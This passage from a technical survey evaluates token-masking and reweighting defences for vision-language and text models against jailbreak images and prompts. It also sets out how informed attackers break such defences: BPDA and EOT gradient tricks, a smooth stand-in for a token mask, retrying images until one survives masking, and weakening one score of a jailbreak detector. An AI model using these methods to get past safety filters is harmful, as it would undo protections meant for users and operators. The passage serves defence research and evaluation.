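SafePTR also worked on the other models, reducing attack success on FigStep from 53.4% to 3.6% for MiniGPT-4 and from 54.4% to 0.4% for DeepSeek-VL2. On JailbreakV-28K, whose attacks rely mainly on text, it cut average attack success on LLaVA-1.5 from 51.7% to 0.9%. Running time on that model rose by only 4%, from 3.52 to 3.67 seconds.

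The main text reports no adaptive attack, and it cites the appendices only for method details, further models and benchmarks, and visualisations. An attacker with the weights could, for example, move the tokens that carry the attack closer to the safety sentence, whose wording is public. They could also design the attack to act after layer 8, when the pruned tokens are back. The layer experiment doesn't rule out the second attack, because whoever made the original jailbreaks had no reason to avoid the early layers.

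### DTR: turning tokens down

*Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Token Reweighting* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic token reweighting (DTR), which gives each visual token a weight between 0 and 1, whereas SafePTR makes a yes-or-no decision about each token.

DTR relies on a refusal direction, d. To compute it, Jiang and colleagues run 32 harmless and 32 harmful text prompts through the model, average the hidden state at the last position for each group, and subtract the harmful average from the harmless one. The vector points from requests the model tends to refuse towards requests it tends to answer. In their account, a jailbreak picture moves a harmful request along d until the model treats it as harmless.

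For each new input, DTR looks for the weights α that minimise

L(α) = f(α) · d / ‖d‖ + λ · ‖f(1) − f(α)‖

where f(α) is the hidden state at the last position after DTR multiplies each visual token eⱼ by its weight αⱼ, and f(1) is the same hidden state with every weight at 1. The first term measures how far the request lies in the harmless direction. Lowering it pulls the request back towards refusal. The second term penalises changes to the hidden state, and λ, which is 0.1 by default, sets the size of the penalty.

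Suppose the first term is 3 for a jailbreak, and lowering the weights of a few tokens reduces it to 1 while moving the hidden state by 4. The loss falls from 3 to 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4, so DTR lowers them. For a harmless question, the best available change might reduce the first term from 1 to 0.9 while moving the hidden state by 2. The loss would rise from 1 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, so DTR leaves the weights unchanged.

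This only works if reweighting can move jailbreaks further towards refusal than ordinary questions. Jiang and colleagues compared 100 jailbreaks from HADES with 100 ordinary questions from MM-Vet and found that the jailbreaks could be moved much further. They call the largest achievable movement the reversal safety-relevant shift, or reversal shift.

DTR takes four optimisation steps and can then delete the tokens with the lowest weights. Jiang and colleagues suggest deleting about 20%. On the strongest version of HADES, attack success fell from 80.8% to 9.1% on LLaVA-1.5, and from 56.9% to 15.9% on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. Average running time rose from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds. On the Llama 2 model, the MM-Vet score for recognising objects stayed at 50.3, but the score for arithmetic dropped from 29.2 to 23.8 and the score for reading text from 33.4 to 30.6. Jiang and colleagues call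 these losses negligible, but the arithmetic score fell by almost a fifth.

DTR's reported settings are puzzling. It uses the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, and AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so four steps would leave every weight at about 0.96 or higher. It would be surprising if scaling tokens down by 4% stopped most jailbreaks, and Jiang and colleagues report that deleting tokens makes little difference to the protection. The description may leave out something important, in which case anyone who rebuilds DTR from the paper to attack it could end up attacking a different defence.

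### DTR's two adaptive tests

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker would try to manipulate the token weights. They found this hard to do directly, so they used a proxy. They ranked the visual tokens of existing jailbreaks by the weights DTR had assigned and set the top or bottom 20% or 50% to zero. They then checked the answers for key phrases that indicate refusal and recorded whether GPT-4o classified them as harmful.

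Removing the low-weight tokens made the model refuse more often. When the high-weight tokens were removed instead, the model often didn't refuse, but its answers tended to be harmless. Jiang and colleagues argue that the low-weight tokens carry the noise that gets past the model's safeguards, while the high-weight tokens carry the content that makes the request meaningful. They conclude that attackers face a dilemma, because strengthening the noise damages the content and preserving the content weakens the noise.

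The test provides little support for this, because nobody optimised a new image. Deleting pieces of a finished attack will usually weaken it, so an attacker would have no reason to do it. Zeroing the low-weight tokens is also just a harsher version of what DTR already does.

The dilemma also assumes that noise and content need different tokens. They are easy to separate in HADES, where the optimised noise is in a separate image appended to the picture. But an attacker who alters every pixel of one picture could perhaps make the same tokens carry both. And if the request is entirely in the text, as with the universal jailbreak images in the GTM tests, the picture doesn't need any meaningful content.

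In their conclusion, Jiang and colleagues partly concede the point by listing attacks designed to get around DTR as a subject for future research, especially attacks optimised for specific harmful tasks.

The CVPR 2026 version of *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* tests DTR against an attack that optimises new images. The attacker starts from HADES jailbreaks that combine a generated picture with noise, and runs projected gradient descent with a bound of 16/255 to make the reversal shift as small as possible. If this works, DTR should process the jailbreak like an ordinary question. The test used the first 50 HADES samples and the Llama 2 model.

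| Images | Success without DTR | Success with DTR |
|---|---|---|
| Original HADES images | 32% | 12% |
| Images optimised to reduce the reversal shift | 68% | 18% |

This is a real adaptive attack, and DTR withstood it fairly well. Under DTR, successful attacks rose from 6 in 50 to 9 in 50 (18%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few cases, though, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 31%.

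Jiang and colleagues again argue that the attacker faces a dilemma, because getting past the safeguards increases the reversal shift and so exposes the attack to DTR, while keeping the shift small leaves the safeguards intact. But in the left-hand column of the table, optimising for a small reversal shift more than doubled the success rate on the undefended model. They attribute this to the refusal direction, which they think gives the attacker a narrower space to search. Even if they are right, optimising for a small shift evidently didn't leave the safeguards intact. It would help to know how far the shift fell, because if it barely changed, DTR may have held because the optimisation went badly.

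The attack was also limited in ways a real jailbreaker wouldn't be. It kept pixel changes within 16/255, and it targeted DTR's score rather than searching directly for harmful answers that survive the reweighting, as a defence-in-the-loop attack would.

### Removing what the text ignores

AMIA and OOD-VTP both assume that a defence should remove the parts of an image that have little connection to the text, but they measure that connection differently.

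*AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides the picture into a 4 by 4 grid before it reaches the model's image encoder. A separate encoder, VisRAG-Ret, converts each square and the user's text into vectors, and AMIA blacks out the three squares with the lowest cosine similarity to the text. That is 19% of the picture, or 108 of the 576 patches in LLaVA-1.5. The black squares still produce visual tokens, so the sequence keeps its length, but any noise in those squares is removed before the image encoder can spread it. AMIA also prompts the model to state the intention behind the request before it answers.

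Zhang, Miao and colleagues tested these parts separately on LLaVA-1.5, using 800 jailbreaks that pair optimised images with HarmBench requests. They report the share of attacks that fail, but the table gives the share that succeed. MMVP is a set of 300 ordinary questions about pictures.

| Defence | Attack success | MMVP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Three random squares black | 41.4% | 59.3% |
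| Three least related squares black | 39.9% | 62.7% |
| Intention prompt only | 21.5% | 63.7% |
| Prompt and random squares | 11.1% | 58.7% |
| Prompt and least related squares | 10.5% | 63.0% |

The prompt provides most of the protection, and masking adds to it. Choosing which squares to mask by their relation to the text hardly improves protection over choosing them at random. The difference is about 12 cases in 800 without the prompt and 5 with it. Text-based selection does preserve ordinary accuracy, which random masking lowers by about five points.

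The random squares are also relevant to GTM, whose experiments lacked such a comparison. They suggest that losing almost any fifth of the picture can break some static attack images. GTM removes only 5% of the tokens, so its score may matter more, but a large fall in static attack success alone is not good evidence that a defence has found the right tokens.

Zhang, Miao and colleagues tested AMIA only on existing attack images. On another set, with noise bounded by 64 and optimised against the models themselves, AMIA stopped every attack, whereas 38.8% of attacks failed on Qwen2-VL without a defence. An attacker who knows about AMIA would probably begin by leaving the three weakest squares unaltered. A jailbreaker writes the text, can run VisRAG-Ret, and would still have thirteen squares to alter.

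OOD-VTP (out-of-distribution visual token pruning) removes tokens inside the language model. Gu and colleagues start from the idea that some visual tokens fit poorly with the language model's representation of text, and that these unfamiliar inputs make its behaviour unpredictable. They calculate a distance for each visual token from attention alone. They take the attention it receives from each token in the last half of the text, averaged over the attention heads, and use the negative of the highest average as the distance.

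OOD-VTP removes visual tokens that no late text token attends to much. For example, if three text tokens give a visual token attention of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.03, its distance is −0.20. If they give another visual token 0.02 each, its distance is −0.02. The second distance is larger, so OOD-VTP prunes the second token first.

This is nearly the reverse of GTM's rule, and the budgets are also very different. Gu and colleagues searched for the best layer and share of tokens to prune, and settled on 50% or 75% of tokens for the three jailbreak collections. The best layer for Qwen2.5-VL was 13 for the FigStep pictures, 11 for MM-SafetyBench and 2 for HADES. An operator doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, so the results with one fixed layer are more realistic. At layer 14, the refusal rate rose from 19.0% to 30.5% on the FigStep pictures, but only from 33.7% to 35.6% on MM-SafetyBench.

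Even with the best layers, OOD-VTP protects less than the other image defences appear to. On Qwen2.5-VL it raised the average refusal rate from 20.4% to 33.7%. On the FigStep pictures, the refusal rate was 31.5% with OOD-VTP, 72.0% with AdaShield, which uses only a safety prompt, and 93.8% with both. Pruning so many tokens also lowered the score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, from 861 to 753 out of 1,000, although the MME score held up.

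In all of these tests, a defence can prevent a harmful answer to a request written in the picture simply by making the request unreadable. Gu and colleagues therefore had the grading model give a separate score when the defended model misunderstood the request, and didn't count these cases as successes. By this measure, the share of successful defences on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 40.0% to 50.1%.

They also found that the choice of tokens to prune matters. Pruning the most distant tokens gave the best protection, random pruning came second, and pruning the least distant tokens made the model less safe. FastV, a method that prunes tokens to save computing time, cut refusals on the FigStep pictures from 19% to zero. So removing tokens can also harm safety, at least for pictures with readable content.

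To test pruning against optimised noise, Gu and colleagues took images that other researchers had built against Qwen2-VL and tried them on its successor, Qwen2.5-VL. Pruning raised the refusal rate from 90.4–93.3% to 97.1–99.0%, depending on the noise bound. The percentages fit a set of 104 prompts, which would mean four to nine extra refusals at each bound. The attack mostly failed on Qwen2.5-VL even without pruning, so the test had little room to show a benefit. It also did not cover an attacker who optimises against Qwen2.5-VL with the pruning in place.

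### Token Highlighter: the same idea for text

Token Highlighter protects text-only models against jailbreak prompts. It assumes that a successful jailbreak makes the model likely to begin with an affirmative reply. It therefore computes the loss for a stock affirmative reply and the gradient of that loss with respect to each prompt token. It then shrinks the vectors of the tokens with the largest gradients by a factor β, which weakens them without deleting them.

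This resembles GTM's ideal score, but uses the stock reply in place of the attacker's unknown target. That substitute seems reasonable for jailbreaks but would suit prompt injections less well, because their targets need not sound affirmative.

*Attention Slipping* (2025), a study of jailbreaks in language models, compares its own defence with Token Highlighter. For Token Highlighter, the study sets the share of highlighted tokens at 25% and β at 0.5, which halves the length of those tokens' embeddings. It also tested β values of 0.125 and 0.25, but chose 0.5 because that brought attack success closest to the level under its own defence, so 0.5 may not be the most protective setting.

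*Dagger Behind Smile* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested Token Highlighter against three jailbreaks on the 520 AdvBench requests. The paper's own method places the harmful request inside a story with a happy ending, Puzzler hides it behind indirect clues, and DeepInception uses a fixed template.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: without defence | With Token Highlighter | Llama 3.3 70B: without defence | With Token Highlighter |
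|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy ending | 95.4% | 46.3% | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Puzzler | 22.3% | 15.4% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepInception | 14.2% | 6.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% |

Token Highlighter stopped about half of the happy-ending attacks that would otherwise have worked on the smaller model, but fewer than one in ten on the larger one. One possible reason is that many ordinary words in a story together lead the model to comply, so shrinking a quarter of the tokens leaves enough of their influence for the attack to work.

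None of the three attacks targets Token Highlighter's gradients, so these results are static. They still give a lower bound on an informed attacker's success rate, because someone who knows the defence can also use the happy-ending prompt unchanged. For the larger model with these settings, that bound is above 60%.

### The five defences compared

| Defence | What picks the tokens | What happens to them | Tests against an informed attacker |
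|---|---|---|---|
| SafePTR | Distance from a safety instruction in two early-middle layers | Prunes 10% of visual and text tokens for two layers, then restores them | None in the main text |
| DTR | Weights optimised along the refusal direction | Scales every visual token by 0 to 1 and can delete the lowest | A proxy that zeroes 20% or 50% of tokens; later, new images that reduce the reversal shift, with 18% success in 50 cases |
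| AMIA | Similarity between parts of the picture and the text | Blacks out 3 of 16 squares and adds an intention prompt | None; existing attack images only |
| OOD-VTP | Low attention from the last half of the text | Prunes 50% or 75% of visual tokens in the jailbreak tests | None in the main paper; noise images transferred from an older model |
| Token Highlighter | Gradient of the loss for an affirmative reply | Halves the vectors of 25% of text tokens in the *Attention Slipping* set-up | Song and colleagues used only attacks that don't target it; up to 62.5% success |

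## The case that informed attackers win

Few of the attacks tested so far were built to beat the defence they faced. The long record of defences for image classifiers, models that assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels, is a reason to expect masking to fail against better-informed attackers. Researchers have tried blanking salient pixels, dropping pixels at random and zeroing parts of the network. Those defences also looked strong at first, but most of the protection disappeared once somebody designed an attack for them. One of these defences chose pixels by their gradients, much as GTM chooses tokens. Against a small patch, the classifier it protected was right 56% of the time when the attacker ignored the defence and 13% of the time when the attacker accounted for it.

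### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Suppose a defence passes each picture x through a cleaning step g before the classifier f, so it computes f(g(x)). If g makes a hard choice, such as rounding a value or picking the top k, its slope is zero or undefined, so projected gradient descent gets no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to solve this problem. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass, then replaces g with a smooth function that behaves similarly when computing gradients in the backward pass.

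A cleaning step should leave an ordinary picture looking much as it did, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing. Its slope is 1, which gives

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the cleaned picture g(x).

In a one-pixel example, the defence rounds the pixel value to the nearest 10, and the attacker wants to make f(z) = z² as large as possible. The pixel starts at 12, so the classifier receives 10 and the output is 100. Rounding removes any tiny change to the pixel, so the true gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. With BPDA, the attacker instead uses the slope of z² at 10, which is 20, and therefore raises the pixel. In steps of 2, the pixel goes to 14, where the output is still 100, and then to 16, which rounds to 20 and gives 400.

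Sometimes the attacker needs a closer approximation of the defence. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. A classifier using this encoding kept 50% accuracy under its inventors' attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump between zero and one with a ramp on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 0%. They used the same bound on the change to each pixel, 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255).

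A token mask is a threshold too, so an attacker could treat it the same way. One smooth stand-in for the mask of token j is

m̃ⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp((sⱼ − c) / T)),

where sⱼ is the token's saliency score, c is the cutoff and T sets how gradual the change is. Take the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, where the defence removes one. Put the cutoff at 4.95 and T at 0.1. The stand-in mask is then 0.38 for the first token, 0.62 for the second and almost exactly 1 for the third. Lowering the first token's score by 0.01 raises its stand-in mask by about 0.02, although the real mask stays at zero. The attacker now has a direction to move in.

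BPDA uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. BPDA's gradients are still slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

### Averaging over random draws

Random defences cause a different problem, because the gradient for one draw may be a poor guide to the next. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws. If t is the random change that the defence makes to the picture, then

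gradient of E[f(t(x))] = E[gradient of f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ gradient of f(tᵢ(x)),

where E is the average over all possible draws and t₁ … tₙ are the ones the attacker samples.

Suppose a defence picks one of three masks with equal probability. Raising a certain pixel's value changes the attacker's score with a slope of −1 under the first two masks and 8 under the third. The average slope is 2, so the attacker should raise the pixel. But projected gradient descent takes steps of a fixed size regardless of the slope's size, so an attacker who samples one mask per step will lower the pixel two times out of three.

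Athalye and colleagues used EOT against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. The defence's inventors had called it computationally "impossible" to attack over so many combinations of size and padding. The inventors' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. EOT reduced it to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier on all ten random draws. If attackers could do the same against random token masks, a planted image would work on the first attempt.

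Stochastic activation pruning is closer to masking, since it randomly zeroes some of a network's internal values, with odds that depend on their size. Its inventors had tested it only against single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten random draws at every step of their attack and cut accuracy to 9% with a perturbation bound of 0.015 and to 0% with a bound of 0.031.

Some defences are both random and impossible to differentiate, so the attacker needs both BPDA and EOT. One such defence drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. Another rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean images. The strongest defences in this family had kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues combined the two techniques to reduce it to 0%, and could force a wrong label of their choice every time. *Stochastic Security* (2020) describes this combination as the strongest known attack on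 defences that process the input first.

GTM isn't random, so a jailbreaker doesn't need expectation over transformation (EOT). A third party has to guess the prompt, and therefore the mask, so they would need to average in the same way over many prompts and their masks.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Nobody could push the accuracy of the other two below what their inventors had claimed. Both use adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures, whereas GTM and most of its relatives leave the model's weights unchanged.

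### Blanking the pixels with the largest gradients

GTM's closest predecessor is digital watermarking, a defence against patches that Hayes proposed in 2018. It computes a saliency map, the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to every pixel, and masks regions where large values are unusually dense. It assumes that a patch strong enough to change the label will produce such a region.

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, looked for patches in a simpler way. A patch tends to be full of sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, so they measured these changes on a scale from 0 to 1 and darkened the pixels in the roughest areas:

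new value = old value × (1 − λ · roughness).

They set λ at up to 2.3 and capped the product at 1. With λ at 2.3, a pixel with a roughness of 0.1 in a flagged area keeps 77% of its value, and one with a roughness of 0.5 goes to zero. This raised accuracy from 11.0% to 70.9% against a patch covering about 2% of the picture.

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked both defences with a square patch restricted to the corners of the picture. They first ran a standard gradient attack that ignored the defence, then one that took it into account. The figures are the share of pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly, so higher is better for the defender.

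| Defence | Attack | 42-pixel patch | 52-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Allows for the defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Local gradients smoothing | Ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradients smoothing | Allows for the defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |

In Naseer and colleagues' tests, a classifier with no defence got 11%, 3% and 1% of pictures right with patches of these sizes. The attacks weren't identical, but very little of the protection from smoothing seems to have remained.

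Chiang and colleagues attacked digital watermarking using BPDA with the simplest stand-in. They ran the masking on the forward pass and treated it as no change on the backward pass. Digital watermarking, like GTM, chose its mask by gradients, yet they broke it without differentiating the saliency map. This weakens the hope that GTM would deter attackers because calculating how its scores respond to each pixel requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes more time and memory. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether the patches escaped the map or still worked after partial masking.

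Smoothing had already passed an adaptive test. Naseer and colleagues tried BPDA on 1,000 pictures, and it succeeded 18% of the time against smoothing, compared with 88% against the undefended classifier. They called smoothing "by far the most resistant" of the defences they compared. But their attack treated smoothing as no change, which is a poor approximation inside the patch, where smoothing pushes pixel values towards zero. Chiang and colleagues instead worked backwards through the smoothing formula. They also had an easier goal, because they accepted any wrong label while Naseer and colleagues aimed for a particular one. This may account for some of the gap between the two teams' results.

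Results from digital watermarking, an earlier defence, also suggest that GTM will reduce accuracy for ordinary users. When Naseer and colleagues ran digital watermarking on 50,000 clean pictures, accuracy dropped from 75.6% to 52.8%, because the saliency map of a harmless picture tends to mark the object itself. Accuracy was higher, at 67.7%, when the pictures contained a small patch, presumably because the patch drew the mask away from the object.

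### AmI and the attacker who kept trying

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work for the idea of using attribution as a defence, including AmI, which detects attacks on face-recognition models. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) assumed that a model should recognise a person by features such as the eyes and nose, and that an attack works through neurons that don't correspond to such features. They counted a neuron as belonging to the nose if its activation changed when they pasted different noses onto one face and stayed the same when they pasted one nose onto different faces.

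AmI builds a copy of the model in which these neurons are stronger and the others weaker. If the copy and the original identify the person in a picture differently, AmI rejects the picture. Tao and colleagues reported that AmI caught 94% of attack images across seven kinds of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91% of ordinary images.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) has a one-word abstract, "No." Carlini's method was very simple. He picked a wrong identity at random, built a high-confidence attack image against the original model alone, and checked whether AmI's second copy of the model made the same mistake. If it didn't, he started again. Every attack eventually succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts, and AmI detected none of the final images.

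Carlini's attack on AmI was a static attack with retries rather than an adaptive one, because the optimisation ignored the defence and he used AmI only to check the results. He expected an attack designed for AmI to be much more efficient.

Four years later, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, generated 6,705 attack images with Carlini's code and confirmed that AmI missed them at its default settings. They then lowered β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons, from 60 to 5, and report that AmI caught all the images it had missed. They also found that AmI's published detection rates depended on β. At the default β, AmI caught 19% of one kind of patch attack, compared with 97% in the original paper. Matching the published rates required β values from 8 to 19, depending on the attack.

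Ma and colleagues take this as a flaw in Carlini's evaluation. Their complaint about the settings is fair, but an attacker who knew that β was 5 would run the search against that version, and Ma and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't report how many ordinary photographs AmI rejects at β = 5. An operator can't choose β to suit an attack that hasn't happened yet.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

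By 2020 nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one, using only techniques already known in the field. The earlier adaptive tests had usually failed because the testers reused an attack from another paper without fitting it to the new defence.

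ME-Net drops a large share of an image's pixels at random, reconstructs the image from the rest, and classifies it with a model trained on images processed the same way. Its inventors tested it against BPDA. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack, accuracy was 35%, or 50% for a version that also used adversarial training. But ME-Net draws a new mask every time, and the attack used only one draw per step. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 masks, accuracy fell to 15% and 32% respectively. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy above 40%, so adding ME-Net to it lowered accuracy under attack.

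They then attacked the ME-Net classifier with no masking in front of it and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the 15% accuracy that had survived therefore seems to come from training on incomplete pictures, and very little from masking at test time, which is the only masking GTM does.

Another of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, has the same kind of selection step as GTM. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, while GTM removes the k highest-scoring tokens and keeps the rest. Its inventors wanted this hard selection to make the gradient unreliable, and it did. Tramèr and colleagues ran ten times as many steps of projected gradient descent as the original test, and the loss still jumped around. Changing an image slightly moved the network from one plateau to another, and the gradient described only the current plateau.

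The new attack estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations around the image at each of 100 steps. The defence's inventors had claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for a standard network and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%. It needed a lot of computing power, but no sophisticated theory of how the top k values change.

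One of the detectors adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way, as they tend to for standard attacks. Its inventors claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made attack images whose scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detector caught none of them. The unusual shift was a feature of existing attacks that an attacker could avoid. The sparsity argument for GTM may rely on a similarly avoidable feature.

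### The same pattern in language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that language-model researchers have forgotten these lessons. Many defences are tested only against a fixed list of old jailbreak prompts, or against a standard attack not adapted to the defence. For each of 12 defences, ranging from extra instructions in the prompt to retraining the model on known attacks, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

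All their attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores them against the defended model, and uses the promising ones to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model writes the prompts and reinforcement learning updates its weights after each round. Another is a genetic search in which a language model suggests the mutations, and a third uses gradients. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants to draw on human creativity. They didn't tightly limit computing power, reasoning that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

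The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In a benchmark for AI agents, these defences let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but the genetic search succeeded over 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Against RPO, which optimises a protective prompt against jailbreaks, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

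A more recent case is JBShield, a jailbreak detector for language models that, like GTM, works on hidden states. It measures how far a prompt's hidden state points in a "toxic" direction and in a "jailbreak" direction, and flags the prompt only if both scores are above their thresholds. Its developers tested attacks that tried to weaken the toxic signal and reported a 0% success rate for them on Llama 3 8B.

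Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker needs to lower only one of the two scores. They adapted GCG, a standard attack that appends optimised text to a harmful request. Their version pushes the hidden state away from the direction associated with refusal and includes JBShield's toxic score in the objective. The toxic score dropped below its threshold while the jailbreak score stayed high, so JBShield didn't flag the prompt. Over five configurations, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. Against the full system, which adds a mitigation step, its success rate reached 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples didn't fix the problem.

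Derya and Sunar criticise defences that reduce everything the model computes to a single decision point. In theory, GTM has a similar weakness, because it ranks tokens only by their effect on the length of one vector at one position in the last layer.

However, they also built a replacement that resisted attacks much better. It compares the hidden states with the refusal direction across several layers and positions, summarises the results in 15 numbers, and flags prompts whose numbers look unusual. With full knowledge of this detector, their best attack succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They argue that a jailbreak has to suppress the refusal signal but must preserve the signal's usual pattern to look harmless, and that it is hard to do both. This may be right, but the same people built the detector and designed the attack, as was also the case for JBShield's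 original 0% result.

### How far the analogy carries

A defender of GTM can reply that none of these cases involved masking the image tokens of a model that writes text. Someone attacking a classifier often needs only a wrong label, and almost any will do. That was the goal in the attacks on AmI and the patch defences, and in all but one of the thirteen attacks by Tramèr and colleagues. An attacker who plants an image may need a model to write an exact command, token by token, which leaves much less room for error.

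This is a good objection to taking the percentages at face value, but attackers have also beaten defences when they needed a precise result. The exception among the thirteen was a speech recogniser. Its defence transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues made recordings that produced their chosen phrase and passed the check every time. The largest change needed in a typical recording was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defence. Jailbreaks also require less precision than injections, since many different harmful answers would satisfy the attacker.

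Images are probably easier to attack than text, so the evidence from text is still relevant. Text comes in separate pieces and changing one word can have unpredictable effects, so Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They also note that gradient methods that need little computation break image defences far better than people can. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of input directly. The researchers attacked Chameleon, a model that converts pictures into tokens through a step with no gradient, and used a smooth approximation of that step to optimise the picture. The resulting images drew out harmful information for 72.5% of prompts. They outperformed text attacks with the same objective, and optimising them took a third of the computation for 50 times as many tokens.

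In the same experiments, Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains the model, was also effective against the images, even though it had been trained only against text attacks. But Nasr and colleagues later used text to bypass it and 11 other defences.

AmI and JBShield are weaker precedents than the patch defences because they are detectors. An attacker can get past a detector by keeping a score under a threshold. That doesn't work against GTM, which ranks the tokens and removes the top 5% however low their scores are. The attacker has to build an attack that works without those tokens or change which ones GTM removes. But GTM never rejects a picture, so the attacker can always use the 95% of tokens that reach the model.

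Carlini's retries would need little change to work against GTM. An attacker with the weights could build many images against the undefended model, run GTM on each, and keep one that still works. About 1.27% of static VMA attacks on LLaVA-1.5 got through GTM. If every attempt independently had that chance, 54 attempts would give about an even chance of success. The real number could be much higher, since some prompts may be harder than others. On Qwen2-VL, none of the static VMA attacks got through. Still, a near-zero success rate per image gives less protection than it appears to when the attacker can test images in private.

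BPDA should also work fairly well against GTM. On the backward pass, it treats the defence as if it changed nothing. This is accurate when the defence changes little, and GTM leaves 95% of the visual tokens unchanged. The approximation is poor only for the masked tokens, where a smooth mask might work better.

Informed attackers haven't always won. Adversarial training withstood them in 2018, and DTR held up fairly well in its inventors' own limited adaptive test. But the record does justify distrusting near-zero attack success rates from static tests, particularly for a defence that picks its mask by gradients and leaves the model unchanged. We can't infer from the record how much of GTM's protection would remain against an informed attacker. The adaptive attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on GTM are more direct evidence, and they did considerably better than the static ones.

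## The case for masks that come with a proof

Digital watermarking and GTM both must find an attack before masking it, and they search using a score that the attacker can influence. A defender can avoid the search by trying a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one must remove the attack wherever it is, and comparing the model's answers. The argument for this approach is that a mask deserves trust against an informed attacker only if its position doesn't depend on a score the attacker can influence. The approach has produced certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can change the result for a given input. Certificates work well for classifiers attacked with small patches, but they are much harder to get for models that write free text, and masking gives no certificate against faint changes to the whole picture.

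### Double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) proposed double masking for image classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to pictures with several labels and still describes it as the state of the art for pictures with one. In *PatchCleanser*'s threat model, the attacker knows every detail of the defence and may put anything inside one square patch, anywhere in the picture. The defender has to know the size of the patch or overestimate it.

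The defender slides a square mask over the picture in steps of s pixels. To make sure that some mask covers the whole of a patch p pixels wide, the mask must be at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. Longer steps mean fewer masks to try, but each one hides more of the picture. The defence then does the following:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the masked picture. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
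2. If they disagree, note the majority label. Take a mask that gave a different label, keep it in place, and add every mask in the set to it, one at a time.
3. If all of these two-mask predictions agree with the minority label, return it. Otherwise discard that label and try the next mask that disagreed with the majority.
4. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

Suppose a picture of a dog is a grid of 6 by 6 squares and the attacker controls a block of 2 by 2. With steps of 2, the mask has to be 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 squares wide. It can cover rows 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6, and the same choices of columns, which gives nine masks. (The last step is shorter because the mask has reached the edge.) In this diagram, X marks the patch and M marks the rest of the only mask that covers all of it:

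```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
M  X  X  .  .  .
M  X  X  .  .  .
M  M  M  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

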